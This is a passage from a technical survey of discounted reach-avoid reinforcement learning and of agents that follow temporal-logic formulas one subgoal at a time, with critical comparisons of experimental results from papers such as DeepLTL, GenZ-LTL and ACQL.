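| 0.9 | 6 | 7 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 69 | 528 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 693 | 5,296 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 6,932 | 52,981 |

Discounting is over-confident for avoid tasks because an episode that ends before a crash counts as a success. It is cautious for reach-avoid tasks, where an episode that ends before the robot arrives counts as a failure.

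Hsu and colleagues prove that, for every system their equation covers, the discounted reach-avoid set never contains a state from which the task is impossible. Stopping now is always one option, so min{r, q} is never higher than the true value, and mixing it in at each step can only lower V. The discounted set grows as γ rises and approaches the true set as γ tends to 1, provided that the true set has an interior and V isn't flat along its boundary.

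How much of the reach-avoid set the equation misses also depends on the margins. With a discount factor of 0.99, the computed set extends 68 cells from the target if r at the target is 1, but only 9 cells if r is 0.1. Rescaling r therefore changes the computed set, even though the target stays the same.

The last column of the table shows why a program can't start with γ very close to 1. Hsu and colleagues found that even starting at 0.99 made convergence extremely slow, and their network couldn't learn the value function well. For their study of how the set grows, they started at 0.8, which in the corridor is high enough to detect success three cells away. They then halved 1 − γ after each twentieth of the training run, capping γ at 0.999999.

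### Four experiments

Hsu and colleagues tested their equation on four simulated systems. They used a table of values in one run and a *double deep Q-network* in the others. This method uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and a second, slowly changing copy of the network to help compute the training targets.

The simplest system is a point that moves upwards at constant speed and can drift left or right or go straight. It has to reach a box without touching three other boxes or leaving the area. The exact reach-avoid set follows from geometry. Q-learning with a table of 81 × 241 cells produced sets that stayed inside the exact one and grew towards it as γ rose. The network's sets behaved similarly, with some errors near the boundary.

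They used the same system to compare the reach-avoid objective with an ordinary sum of rewards, in 50 training runs each. The sum included a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe set. With a penalty of 0.1, learning was much slower than with the reach-avoid objective. With a penalty of 1, training produced a reasonable set, but the final success rate was lower and the paths often passed close to the obstacles.

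A second layout had two thin obstacles below the target. The reach-avoid policy chose correctly almost everywhere, while the policy trained on summed rewards succeeded only from near the target. Ending each training episode at a collision helped at the sides, but in the middle the point still ran into the obstacles. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changed so abruptly at the top of the obstacles that the reward for reaching the target hardly spread to the states below them.

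The reach-avoid objective did better in the comparison, but the discount factors also differed, with γ = 0.95 for the sum of rewards and γ = 0.9999 for the reach-avoid equation. At 0.95, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its original value, so some of the difference in results may come from the discount factor.

The second system is a car that moves at constant speed and can turn left, turn right or go straight. It starts inside a large circle and must reach a smaller circle in the middle before leaving the large one. Its state is two coordinates and a heading. Hsu and colleagues trained one car with a tight turning circle and one with a wider one. Geometry gives the exact solution here too, and the learned value function didn't match it closely.

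The third system is the Lunar Lander, a standard RL test in which a spacecraft has a main engine and two side engines. Its state has six dimensions: position, tilt, and the rates at which they change. The lander has to reach a rectangular region without touching the ground or the edges of the screen. The set computed after 5 million network updates varied with the initial speed as expected. For instance, a sideways speed enlarged the losing region next to the walls and obstacles. The state has too many dimensions for a comparison with a grid solution.

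The last system is a pursuit game between two identical cars. The attacker wins by reaching the target circle before the defender comes within 0.25 of the attacker. The network learned values for all nine combinations of the two cars' moves, and the attacker chose its move against the defender's best reply.

For the last three systems, Hsu and colleagues compared the sign of the network's value with what happened when they ran the learned policy. A *false success* is a state where the network predicts success but the policy fails, and a *false failure* is the reverse.

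| System | State dimensions | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car, wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

These rates compare the network's predictions with the policy's results, not with the exact solution. If the network predicts failure and the policy fails, the state counts as correct, even if a better policy would have succeeded. The theorem about caution also guarantees little about a trained network. An exact solution of the discounted equation would have no false successes, but the networks had many, and more in six dimensions than in three.

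Running the policy isn't a full test in the pursuit game either, because the defender's policy is also learned, so Hsu and colleagues searched for better defences. They divided 50 steps into ten intervals, let the defender hold one of its three moves in each, and tried all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations against the learned attacker, with a second round if the game was still undecided. In 33% of the sampled states where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, at least one combination stopped the attacker. In one case the learned defender had chased the attacker, while the better defence blocked the attacker's path to the target. Where the learned defender had won, the search gave a different result in only 1.2% of the states.

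### A check at run time

The network's value is too unreliable to decide whether a state is safe, but the policy that comes with it may still be good. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat it as an "untrusted oracle" and test it in a simulator while the system is running. Suppose another program, trained to drive fast, proposes an action. The check

1. simulates that action,
2. simulates the reach-avoid policy from the resulting state, and
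3. allows the action if this simulated run reaches the target safely.

Otherwise the system follows the reach-avoid policy. If the simulator is accurate and the system starts in a state that passes the test, the system always has a plan that has already succeeded in simulation. This holds even if the network has learned a bad policy, which only makes the check reject more actions.

For the two cars, this check reduced the false-success rate to zero by construction. The false-failure rates were 4.8% and 2.5%, which must refer to states where another policy would have succeeded. The check doesn't guarantee zero false successes in the pursuit game, because a simulation covers only one defence and the real defender may choose another.

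Another limitation is that the check keeps the target within reach but doesn't make the system go there. In the loading bay, a program that always proposes waiting on A1 passes every time, because the robot could still set off at the next step. Unless the designer adds a deadline, the check enforces something closer to the weak until than to the reach-avoid objective.

### Discounting without changing the sign

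The next repair returned to the idea that Akametalu and colleagues had rejected, which is to multiply the margins themselves by γᵗ. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the score of a trajectory as

max over t of min { γᵗ r(x_t), min over s ≤ t of γˢ q(x_s) }.

Discounting distorts the sizes of these margins, but γᵗ is positive, so it can't change their signs. The score is positive exactly when the system reaches the target safely at some time. With an opponent who picks d after seeing u, the Bellman equation is

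V(x) = min { q(x), max { r(x), γ · max over u of min over d of V(next state) } }.

The earlier proof that the update is a contraction also applies here. In the safe corridor, the value at distance k is now γᵏ, which is positive at any distance. The set of states with V > 0 is the exact reach-avoid set for every γ between 0 and 1, so there is no need to raise γ during training.

A robot in the locked room can't reach the target and has a value of exactly 0, so only values strictly above 0 count as success. With γ = 0.9, a robot 44 cells from the target has a value just below 0.01, which a network with errors of 0.01 may not distinguish from 0. For distant successes like this one, Hsu and colleagues' equation gives the wrong sign, while the newer one gives the right sign by a margin too small for a network to learn reliably.

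The first guess matters again here because it can give the value the wrong sign. If value iteration starts from 1 in the locked room, the value after n rounds is γⁿ, which tends to 0 but is always positive, so it wrongly indicates success however long the program runs. Starting from min{r, q} gives −γⁿ, which correctly indicates failure. Li and colleagues trained their network with conservative Q-learning, which guards against this kind of error by deliberately keeping value estimates low.

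They also prove that V changes gradually from state to state if γ times the system's stretching factor is below 1. That factor is the most that one step can multiply the distance between two states. If one step can move two states at most 10% further apart, the condition requires γ to be below about 0.91. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) added tests that certify parts of the learned set after training, even with bounded disturbances. They tried the method on a small racing drone with 12 state dimensions and on a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with 10.

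The same approach works in continuous time, where the factor is e^(−λt) for some discount rate λ. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2025) proves that the resulting value function gives the exact reach-avoid set for any positive rate. This function is also the unique viscosity solution of a Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, and its Bellman update is a contraction.

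They then turn to *stabilise-avoid* problems, in which the system must stay safe forever and settle in a small region inside the target. They combine the reach-avoid value with a second function, which multiplies the distance from the region by a growing factor, e^(θt), and takes the largest result over time. That result is finite only if the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−θt), so a finite value means the system converges. They test both methods on a car with three state dimensions.

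For random systems, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the probability of success as Xue and Ong do, so later arrivals count for less. For a fixed policy, this value is positive at exactly the states where the undiscounted probability of a safe arrival is positive, so its sign alone can't distinguish a policy that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 1%.

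### Bounds that hold at every round

An equation whose solution has the right sign is of limited use if the program only approximates that solution. In November 2025, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai showed in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* how to bound the discounted value of Li and colleagues' 2022 equation above and below.

Their program divides the state space into cells. For the lower bound, it takes the smallest margins possible in a cell and the worst cell that each action might lead to. For the upper bound, it takes the largest margins and the best next cell. The lower bound starts at the cell's lowest min{r, q} and rises, while the upper bound starts at its highest q and falls. Both bounds are valid after every round, so the user can stop at any time. A cell with a positive lower bound belongs to the reach-avoid set,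 and a cell whose upper bound is zero or less lies outside it. The program splits the remaining cells and repeats the calculation. The upper bound requires either a finite set of actions or an extra allowance for the gaps between actions.

Discounting has an advantage here because the value limits the arrival time. A success at step t can score at most γᵗr*, where r* is the highest target margin. If the lower bound on the value at the start is v, the corresponding policy therefore reaches the target within log(v/r*)/log γ steps. With γ = 0.96, r* = 0.5 and v = 0.1, it arrives within 39 steps.

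For a car that had to drive round an obstacle to a target, the program used 120³ cells, about 1.7 million. It took under three seconds to prove success for 57% of them and failure for 27%. Tabbara and colleagues then simulated the car from one random start in each successful cell, and it reached the target within its time limit in every run. An existing tool, ROCS 2.0, took 18 seconds on a comparable grid and certified less of the set.

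The method needs a model of the system and a limit on how fast the system and the margins can change. It also still uses a grid, which takes more memory and computation as the number of dimensions grows. In systems with two to four dimensions, it classified between 88% and 98% of the space. With a five-dimensional bicycle model, it had classified 11.5% when the next refinement used up the computer's 18 gigabytes of memory.

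The exact discount works less well for avoid problems. If a system can stay safe forever, its discounted margins shrink towards zero, so every safe state has value 0 and no lower bound on that value can be positive. Tabbara and colleagues therefore use γ = 1 for avoid problems and start the iteration from the right initial guess.

In July 2026, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, worked out the continuous-time version for reaching alone and avoiding alone. For reaching, with σ as the length of one update in seconds, their equation is

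V(x) = max over u of max { max over s ≤ σ of e^(−λs) r(x(s)), e^(−λσ) V(x(σ)) }.

The first term covers an arrival during the next σ seconds, and the second covers everything later. The update shrinks the difference between any two value estimates by a factor of e^(−λσ), about 0.95 in the experiments, and its solution agrees with the Hamilton–Jacobi value function. El-Hajj and colleagues write that earlier work had achieved either a contraction or the exact set, but not both. This claim overlooks the reach-avoid equations of 2022 and 2025.

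El-Hajj and colleagues trained networks on a point mass that had to reach a target and on a car that had to avoid a disc. The point mass can reach its target from everywhere, so its set has no boundary to compare. For the car, the boundary of the learned set closely matched that of an undiscounted grid solution. Training used a known model of each system. It is an open question whether training always converges, because fitting a network after each update can undo the contraction. They leave reach-avoid problems, disturbances and random dynamics to future work.

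## Agents that follow a formula one subgoal at a time, from 2021

With the rewards from Hahn and colleagues or Bozkurt and colleagues, an agent learns to satisfy a single formula, so it must be retrained from scratch for each new one. But different formulas often share steps. A robot that has learned to reach the dock without touching oil can reuse that skill in any task that includes this step. Starting in 2021, several groups trained policies for the individual steps, most of which are reach-avoid problems.

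### Reading subgoals off an automaton

The subgoals come from the formula's automaton. At each moment, the set of true propositions, called a *label*, determines the automaton's next state. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, sort the labels by where they lead. A *reach* label moves the automaton to a new state on a path to acceptance, while an *avoid* label moves it off every such path. The current subgoal is to produce a reach label before any avoid label.

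Suppose a hospital robot must stay out of the ward (a) until it has washed at the sink (g), then stay away from the bins (b) until it reaches the operating theatre (h). The formula is ¬a U (g ∧ (¬b U h)). If these places don't overlap, the formula's automaton makes the following transitions and otherwise stays in its current state.

| Automaton state | Ward (a) | Bins (b) | Sink (g) | Theatre (h) |
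|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unwashed** | go to Failed | stay | go to Washed | stay |
| **Washed** | go to Last chance | go to Unwashed | stay | go to Done |
| **Last chance** | stay | go to Failed | stay | go to Done |

In Unwashed, the subgoal is to reach g while avoiding a. In Washed, the direct way to Done is to reach h while avoiding b. The automaton needs a further state beyond these two stages because the formula allows second attempts. A robot that touches the bins after washing can go back and wash again if it hasn't been in the ward, but if it has, touching the bins ends the task.

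Guo and colleagues write that the formula can no longer be satisfied after an avoid label. This is true of label a in state Unwashed but not of label b in state Washed, which their rule would also class as avoid in this automaton. The subgoals can therefore be stricter than the formula, which matters if the only way to the theatre leads past the bins.

A formula that can be satisfied in more than one way has several possible subgoals at once. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives the example FG a ∨ F b, which means "stay in a forever from some point on, or visit b". Its automaton starts in q₀ and moves to the accepting state q₁ when the agent visits b. As in the automaton for FG g, the agent can instead announce that it will stay in a forever from now on, which moves the automaton to another accepting state, q₂.

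Because the automaton has finitely many states, it can visit accepting states infinitely often only by returning to one it has visited before. A program can therefore find all the routes with a depth-first search, which

1. follows transitions from the current state to an accepting state,
2. continues until it returns to a state already on the path, and
3. backtracks to try the transitions it has not yet followed.

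Each result has the shape of a lasso, a path that ends in a cycle. The example has two.

| Lasso | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| q₀, q₁, q₁, … | b | nothing |
| q₀, q₂, q₂, … | the announcement, then a at every step | every label without a |

For a task that finishes, such as visiting b, the cycle is a single state that loops back to itself. For GF blue ∧ GF green, the cycle includes a visit to each colour, and the list of subgoals never ends.

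### Planning over learned subtasks

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduces DIRL, an algorithm that uses a planner to choose between routes. DIRL accepts tasks in a small language with commands for achieving a condition, keeping another condition true meanwhile, doing one task after another, and choosing between tasks. It turns the task into a graph without cycles, where the vertices are regions to reach and the edges are subtasks with safety conditions.

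In one example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms. It has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right corner and then the top-right corner, avoiding an obstacle throughout. DIRL trains a separate neural network for each edge, estimates its probability of success, p, from simulated runs, and gives the edge a weight of −log p. Adding the weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed.

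Suppose the robot gets to the top-left corner with probability 0.9 and from there to the final corner with probability 0.8. It gets to the bottom-right corner with probability 0.99, but a door locks behind it and it can go no further. The negative log probabilities along the path through the top-left corner add up to 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72. For the other path, the sum is infinite. A robot that considered only its next subgoal would go to the bottom-right corner and get stuck.

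The task description contains no information about doors, so DIRL has to learn the costs. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores a graph in order of distance from the start, and trains the policy for an edge only when the search needs that edge's cost. Training begins from the states where the earlier policies actually end up, because a policy trained from other parts of a room might fail from there. The resulting path probability is a lower bound on the chance of completing the task, since the robot might also complete it another way.

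Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DIRL on five increasingly long tasks in a 16-room building, running each ten times. None of the earlier methods learned any task beyond the second. DIRL learned all five, and the number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges. It also learned to pick up and place a block with a simulated robot arm whose state has 25 dimensions.

DIRL follows the same plan from every state in a region, although the best route may depend on where in the region the robot arrives. It also assumes that the simulator can restart from any previously visited state. In *T4NMTD*, Miao, Lu and colleagues (2026) add that the user must set a limit on the training steps for each subtask, which requires knowing how hard the subtasks are.

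### One policy for many formulas

To follow a new formula without further training, an agent needs a policy that takes the task as an input. In Vaezipoor and colleagues' *LTL2Action* (2021), that input is everything that remains of the formula. After each step, a procedure called *formula progression* rewrites the formula to leave only what the agent still has to do. The rule for "until" is

prog(φ₁ U φ₂) = prog(φ₂) ∨ (prog(φ₁) ∧ (φ₁ U φ₂)).

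If φ is the hospital robot's formula, washing changes it to (¬b U h) ∨ φ, which means "go on to the theatre, or start again". If the robot then enters the ward, only ¬b U h remains. These two formulas correspond to the automaton states Washed and Last chance. *PlatoLTL* (2026) notes that this correspondence holds in general.

A graph neural network encodes the formula's syntax tree for the policy. The agent earns its reward when the remaining formula becomes "true", so the method works only for tasks that a finite trajectory can complete. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) illustrates progression with F(r ∧ FG y). Once the robot has visited r, FG y remains, and no finite number of steps can make it "true".

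GCRL-LTL, which Qiu, Mao and Zhu published in 2023, also handles tasks that never end. It learns policies for reaching individual propositions and picks a path through the formula's Büchi automaton with a weighted graph search. Jackermeier and Abate object that it considers safety only while carrying out the path, not while choosing it. They also call it *myopic*, because it completes each subgoal without regard to the next. If the task is to visit a blue area and then a green one, a myopic robot drives to the nearest blue area, even if another blue area lies right next to the green one. GCRL-LTL doesn't estimate how well the rest of the task will go from where each subgoal ends.

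DeepLTL gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals along a path. For the hospital robot's direct path, the sequence is "reach g, avoid a" and then "reach h, avoid a and b". The ward appears in the second step because DeepLTL starts by avoiding every label that takes the automaton off the chosen path. This can be too restrictive, so the agent drops any label whose occurrence would lower its estimated value by less than a set threshold. Entering the ward after washing lowers the value only a little, because the robot can still go straight to the theatre.

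The network processes the sequence backwards because the earliest subgoals matter most for the next action. If the sequence is infinite, the program repeats its cycle only a fixed number of times. During training, the agent receives random sequences, with a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for producing an avoid label. Training starts with single subgoals and moves on to longer sequences as the agent improves. When the agent gets a new formula, it estimates the value of every path from its current position and follows the best one. Jackermeier and Abate deliberately made later steps count for less, so that the agent may accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for finishing sooner.

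The experiments compared DeepLTL, GCRL-LTL and LTL2Action in three environments. *LetterWorld* is a 7 × 7 grid with letters in random cells. In *ZoneEnv*, a robot with distance sensors drives among randomly placed coloured areas. *FlatWorld* has coloured areas that can overlap. Each agent trained for 15 million steps with each of five random seeds, then ran 500 episodes per seed. On six finite ZoneEnv formulas, DeepLTL had success rates between 0.90 and 0.98, GCRL-LTL between 0.85 and 0.89, and LTL2Action between 0.14 and 0.93. DeepLTL was also faster, averaging 303 steps on one of these formulas, compared with 452 for GCRL-LTL.

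### GenZ-LTL and single subgoals

Guo and colleagues went back to single subgoals because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and a policy trained on short sequences can fail on longer ones. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current subgoal, made up of one reach label and a set of avoid labels. The program draws subgoals at random during training. When the robot completes one, it gets another and continues from where it is. If it encounters an avoid label, the episode ends. Unlike DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL doesn't need a schedule of increasingly hard tasks.

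GenZ-LTL's other main change is to treat avoidance as a constraint that no reward can outweigh. DeepLTL penalizes avoid labels, but its preference for finishing sooner can still lead it to take a quick, risky route.

It takes this constraint from *reachability-constrained RL*, which Yu and colleagues introduced in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). This approach learns two value functions for the policy. V_r is the usual discounted sum of rewards, and V_q is the score from the avoid problem, the lowest safety margin q that the policy will meet.

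The *largest feasible set* S contains every state from which some policy can keep this margin at zero or above. The policy should then

- maximise V_r(x) subject to V_q(x) ≥ 0, if x is in S, and
- maximise V_q(x), if x is outside S, where a violation is unavoidable.

The difficulty, as Ganai and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows S in advance. The program therefore works with a single expression,

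V_r(x) + λ(x) · V_q(x), with λ(x) ≥ 0,

in which another network supplies the weight λ(x). Training adjusts the policy to raise this expression and λ to lower it. Where V_q is negative, λ grows until safety outweighs any possible reward. Where the policy is safe, λ shrinks towards zero and the policy can concentrate on the reward. Yu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a local optimum. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) refines the objective outside S by minimising the discounted total of the violations instead of the worst one, which encourages the system to return to safety.

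Guo and colleagues describe S as the states from which the agent can reach a goal safely, but their formula for S covers only safety. The set they describe and the set the formula defines can each include states that the other lacks, as A5 and B3 in the loading bay showed. The mismatch matters less in ZoneEnv, where nothing moves a robot into an unsafe area after it has stopped.

### Fewer inputs and a way out of dead ends

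There are many possible subgoals, even taken one at a time. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels, and a simple encoding of a subgoal takes n + 2ⁿ bits, which is 20 bits for four colours and 1,034 for ten. GenZ-LTL avoids this encoding by changing what the policy observes. Once the subgoal is fixed, the robot only has to distinguish between places to reach, places to avoid and places to ignore.

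The robot in ZoneEnv has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL gives the policy the readings for the reach colour and merges those for all the avoid colours by keeping the shortest distance in each direction. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach yellow, avoid magenta" then become the same problem. *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark suite for agents of this kind, points out that people have to design this reduction by hand. The reduction also requires similar sensor readings for every proposition, so it wouldn't help with a new proposition about, say, the robot's speed.

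When GenZ-LTL receives a formula, it lists the possible subgoals and picks the one with the highest V_r + λ · V_q. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. It also has a time limit, which is the longest time any subgoal took at the end of training plus a margin. If the agent exceeds the limit, it marks the subgoal as unachievable and tries another.

Guo and colleagues tested the time limit on ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta). The blue and green areas were closer to the robot than the magenta area, but they didn't overlap, so blue ∧ green was impossible to satisfy. The other agents tended to get stuck trying to reach blue and green at once, while GenZ-LTL abandoned that subgoal and drove to magenta.

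A time limit can't undo a bad choice of subgoal, though. In the building with nine rooms, GenZ-LTL could choose the bottom-right corner because it is easier to reach. The door would then lock and the automaton would move on, leaving only a subgoal that the robot couldn't complete. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's greedy choice of subgoals can lead it to report failure on a task that is possible. They suggest trying the possible sequences of subgoals one after another if the agent can return to the start.

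### How GenZ-LTL compares

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings, a 2024 method by Yalcinkaya and colleagues that uses a pre-trained encoding of automata. They ran 100 trajectories for each of five seeds. Eight of their 16 finite formulas came from the DeepLTL experiments, and Guo and colleagues wrote the other eight, which had longer sequences and more labels to avoid. The averages for the four harder formulas in ZoneEnv were as follows.

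| Agent | Success rate | Violation rate | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.01 | 409 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.03 | 505 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.70 | 0.09 | 606 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.70 | 0.00 | 647 |
| LTL2Action | 0.12 | 0.17 | 886 |

On the four easier ZoneEnv formulas, GenZ-LTL had a success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.91 for DeepLTL, but DeepLTL took fewer steps (220, compared with 255). DeepLTL had probably met similar sequences in training, so looking ahead seems to save time when the sequence is familiar.

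On the harder LetterWorld formulas, GenZ-LTL had a success rate of 0.95 and DeepLTL had 0.76. Part of this gap may come from the test procedure. Guo and colleagues made every agent choose actions deterministically. Jackermeier and Abate had let DeepLTL sample actions from its learned distribution, and measured success rates of at least 0.97 on their five LetterWorld formulas. When Guo and colleagues allowed sampling too, DeepLTL succeeded more often but also broke more safety conditions.

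They then tried longer chains in ZoneEnv, with up to 12 places to visit in order or up to five reach-avoid stages. GenZ-LTL kept a high success rate and few violations. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL got worse more quickly as the chains of places grew, and GCRL-LTL often ran out of time. GenZ-LTL also handled colours it had never seen in training. On three-stage tasks, its success rate was 0.96 with the original four colours and 0.93 with ten. The other agents encode each colour separately, so they can't follow a formula with a new colour without retraining.

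When a four-legged robot replaced the wheeled one, GenZ-LTL succeeded on 93% of the harder tasks and DeepLTL on none. DeepLTL succeeded on only 9% of the easier tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's low scores partly to its difficulty in learning to walk without falling, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it follows formulas.

Test episodes for tasks that never end were ten times as long as training episodes. The table gives the share of ZoneEnv runs that entered a forbidden area.

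| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting blue and green, avoid yellow and magenta | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green, avoid magenta | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Settle in yellow, avoid the other colours | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The formula forbids a violation at any time, but the test covers only 10,000 steps, so a violation rate of 7% does not mean that the agent satisfies the formula in 93% of runs. If the risk per step stayed the same, about half the runs would fail within 100,000 steps.

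Guo and colleagues tested which parts of GenZ-LTL mattered by putting the area to avoid directly between the robot and its target. GenZ-LTL was safer than DeepLTL even without the reduced observations, which improved it further. They conclude that solving one subgoal at a time generalises better than conditioning on sequences. However, the two methods also handle safety differently, and they did not test DeepLTL with the same safety constraint and reduced observations. The benefit of single subgoals could therefore be smaller than the measured difference between the methods.

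The environments are also well suited to greedy choices. In both LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, the agent can usually turn back, so a badly chosen subgoal tends to delay the agent instead of making the task impossible. Results from these two navigation environments can't show how the method would perform where mistakes are permanent, as they are on the loading bay's belt.

### Learning one formula on harder robots

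*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) combines subgoals with a safety constraint to learn to satisfy a single formula. Its algorithm, ACQL, treats a label as unsafe in an automaton state only if the label leads to a state from which the automaton can't reach acceptance. For the hospital robot, touching the bins is therefore unsafe in the state Last chance but not in Washed.

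ACQL includes the positions of the current subgoals in the agent's state, which makes *hindsight experience replay* possible. If the agent misses its subgoal and ends up somewhere else, the program also stores a copy of the run with that place as the subgoal. The copy is an example of how to reach a place, so the agent can learn before it has completed any part of the task.

ACQL estimates the lowest safety margin that will follow each action, using the 2019 equation of Fisac and colleagues. That equation underestimates the danger of distant crashes, so ACQL moves the equation's discount factor towards 1 during training. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose estimated lowest margin is positive. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges for finite systems if the learning rates shrink suitably.

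They tested it in simulation on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. They compared it with the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each subgoal and penalises unsafe steps, and with a method that uses *reward machines*, automata that define the rewards, and ends a run when a violation occurs. Each result covers five seeds of 16 episodes each. The table gives success rates in per cent for the point mass, the quadcopter and the four-legged robot, in that order.

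| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and always avoid an obstacle | 100, 95, 85 | 0, 15, 9 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Avoid an obstacle until the first goal, then reach a second | 60, 98, 88 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Alternate between two goals and always avoid an obstacle | 63, 83, 78 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last task, success meant completing one safe round trip within 1,000 steps. The point mass's 60% success rate has a standard deviation of 55 points across the five seeds, as would happen if three seeds always succeeded and two never did. On two tasks with nothing to avoid, the Logical Options Framework succeeded between 76% and 100% of the time and ACQL between 84% and 100%, so ACQL's clear advantage is in the tasks with obstacles.

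Manganaris and colleagues also changed one part of ACQL at a time. When they replaced the lowest future margin with a discounted sum of violations, the success rate on tasks with obstacles fell from 75% to 5%. This supports a reachability constraint more directly than the comparison between GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL does, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. Without hindsight experience replay, the success rate over all tasks except the alternating one fell from 92% to 13%.

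They then trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a storage cabinet in order without touching the walls or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they also used it on a real arm in a cabinet that matched the simulated one exactly. ACQL requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, which rules out reach-and-stay tasks. Its estimate of the reward, like GenZ-LTL's, also doesn't fully account for the subgoals after the current ones.

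### Successors in 2026

T4NMTD, the method of Miao and colleagues, learns its subtasks in parallel. It groups the automaton's transitions by the propositions they require to be true or false, which gives at most two subtasks per proposition, and trains a policy for each subtask. When a subtask ends, its learning target includes the value that the next subtask's network assigns to the state where it ended. This makes the policies less myopic, because each is trained to end in a state that suits the next subtask as well as to finish quickly. T4NMTD handles only tasks that end after finitely many steps.

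*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) also criticises single-subgoal methods as myopic. Like DeepLTL, it uses sequences, but it replaces the sets of labels with Boolean formulas. For example, with four colours that may overlap, the formula "blue and not green" covers four labels, which DeepLTL would have to list one by one.

Results from navigation may not carry over to other tasks. When *PlatoLTL* tried LTL2Action on a task with a robot arm and cubes, the agent showed no sign of learning, even with an improved training scheme. *Jaxolotl* includes a version of ZoneEnv for a robot arm, but the task is still to reach some zones and avoid others.

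Nearly all of these agents also depend on a function that determines which propositions are true in each state. A robot with only a camera would have to learn what counts as "blue" or "at the sink". Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train the policy together with a network that recognises the propositions. The network learns without labels, using only the formulas and whether each run ended in success, failure or neither. For example, if a run fails on "no lava until the egg", the robot must have entered lava before it found the egg. In a grid world and a continuous navigation task, both with images as input, the agent did nearly as well as one given the true labels. The tests covered only finite tasks in which exactly one proposition is true at a time.

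## Adding cost, staying and changeable goals, from 2023

A drone can meet a reach-avoid objective by reaching its landing pad safely, even if it then slides off and crashes or has used almost all its battery. The designer also has to fix the target and the unsafe set before training, so a network trained for one room may be useless after someone moves the furniture. Since 2023, researchers have worked on all three limitations, mostly by changing the target or the state so that a reach-avoid solver can handle the new task.

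### Arriving slowly enough to stay

The task of reaching a target, staying there and never being unsafe is written FG r ∧ G q in LTL. The system has to enter the target in a state from which it can stay there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cart on a track, where the target is the stretch within 1 metre of the origin. The motor can brake the cart at up to 3 m/s², but a disturbance can oppose the braking by up to 2 m/s², which leaves 1 m/s² of braking in the worst case.

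A cart moving at v m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs v²/2 metres to stop. If it enters the target at 3 m/s, it needs 4.5 metres, but the target is only 2 metres long. It can stay if it enters at 2 m/s or less, and at the middle of the target the limit is about 1.4 m/s. The safe combinations of position and speed from which the cart can remain in the target forever form the target's *stay set*, also called the viability kernel. To stay in the target, a cart approaching at 3 m/s has to start braking at least 2.5 metres before it, but a plain reach-avoid objective doesn't require the cart to brake.

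Reach-and-stay is therefore a reach-avoid problem with the stay set as its target. Chenevert and colleagues solve it in two rounds of training. The first round finds the stay set from the equation

H(x) = min { r(x), q(x), γ · max over u of min over d of H(next state) }.

As in other discounted avoid problems, H is 0 in the stay set and negative elsewhere. A target margin of 0 would give the system no incentive to enter the stay set, so the method replaces H with a positive r inside that set. The second round solves the discounted reach-avoid equation from 2022 with this new function as the target margin. At run time, the system follows the reach-avoid policy until it enters the stay set, then switches to the policy from the first round.

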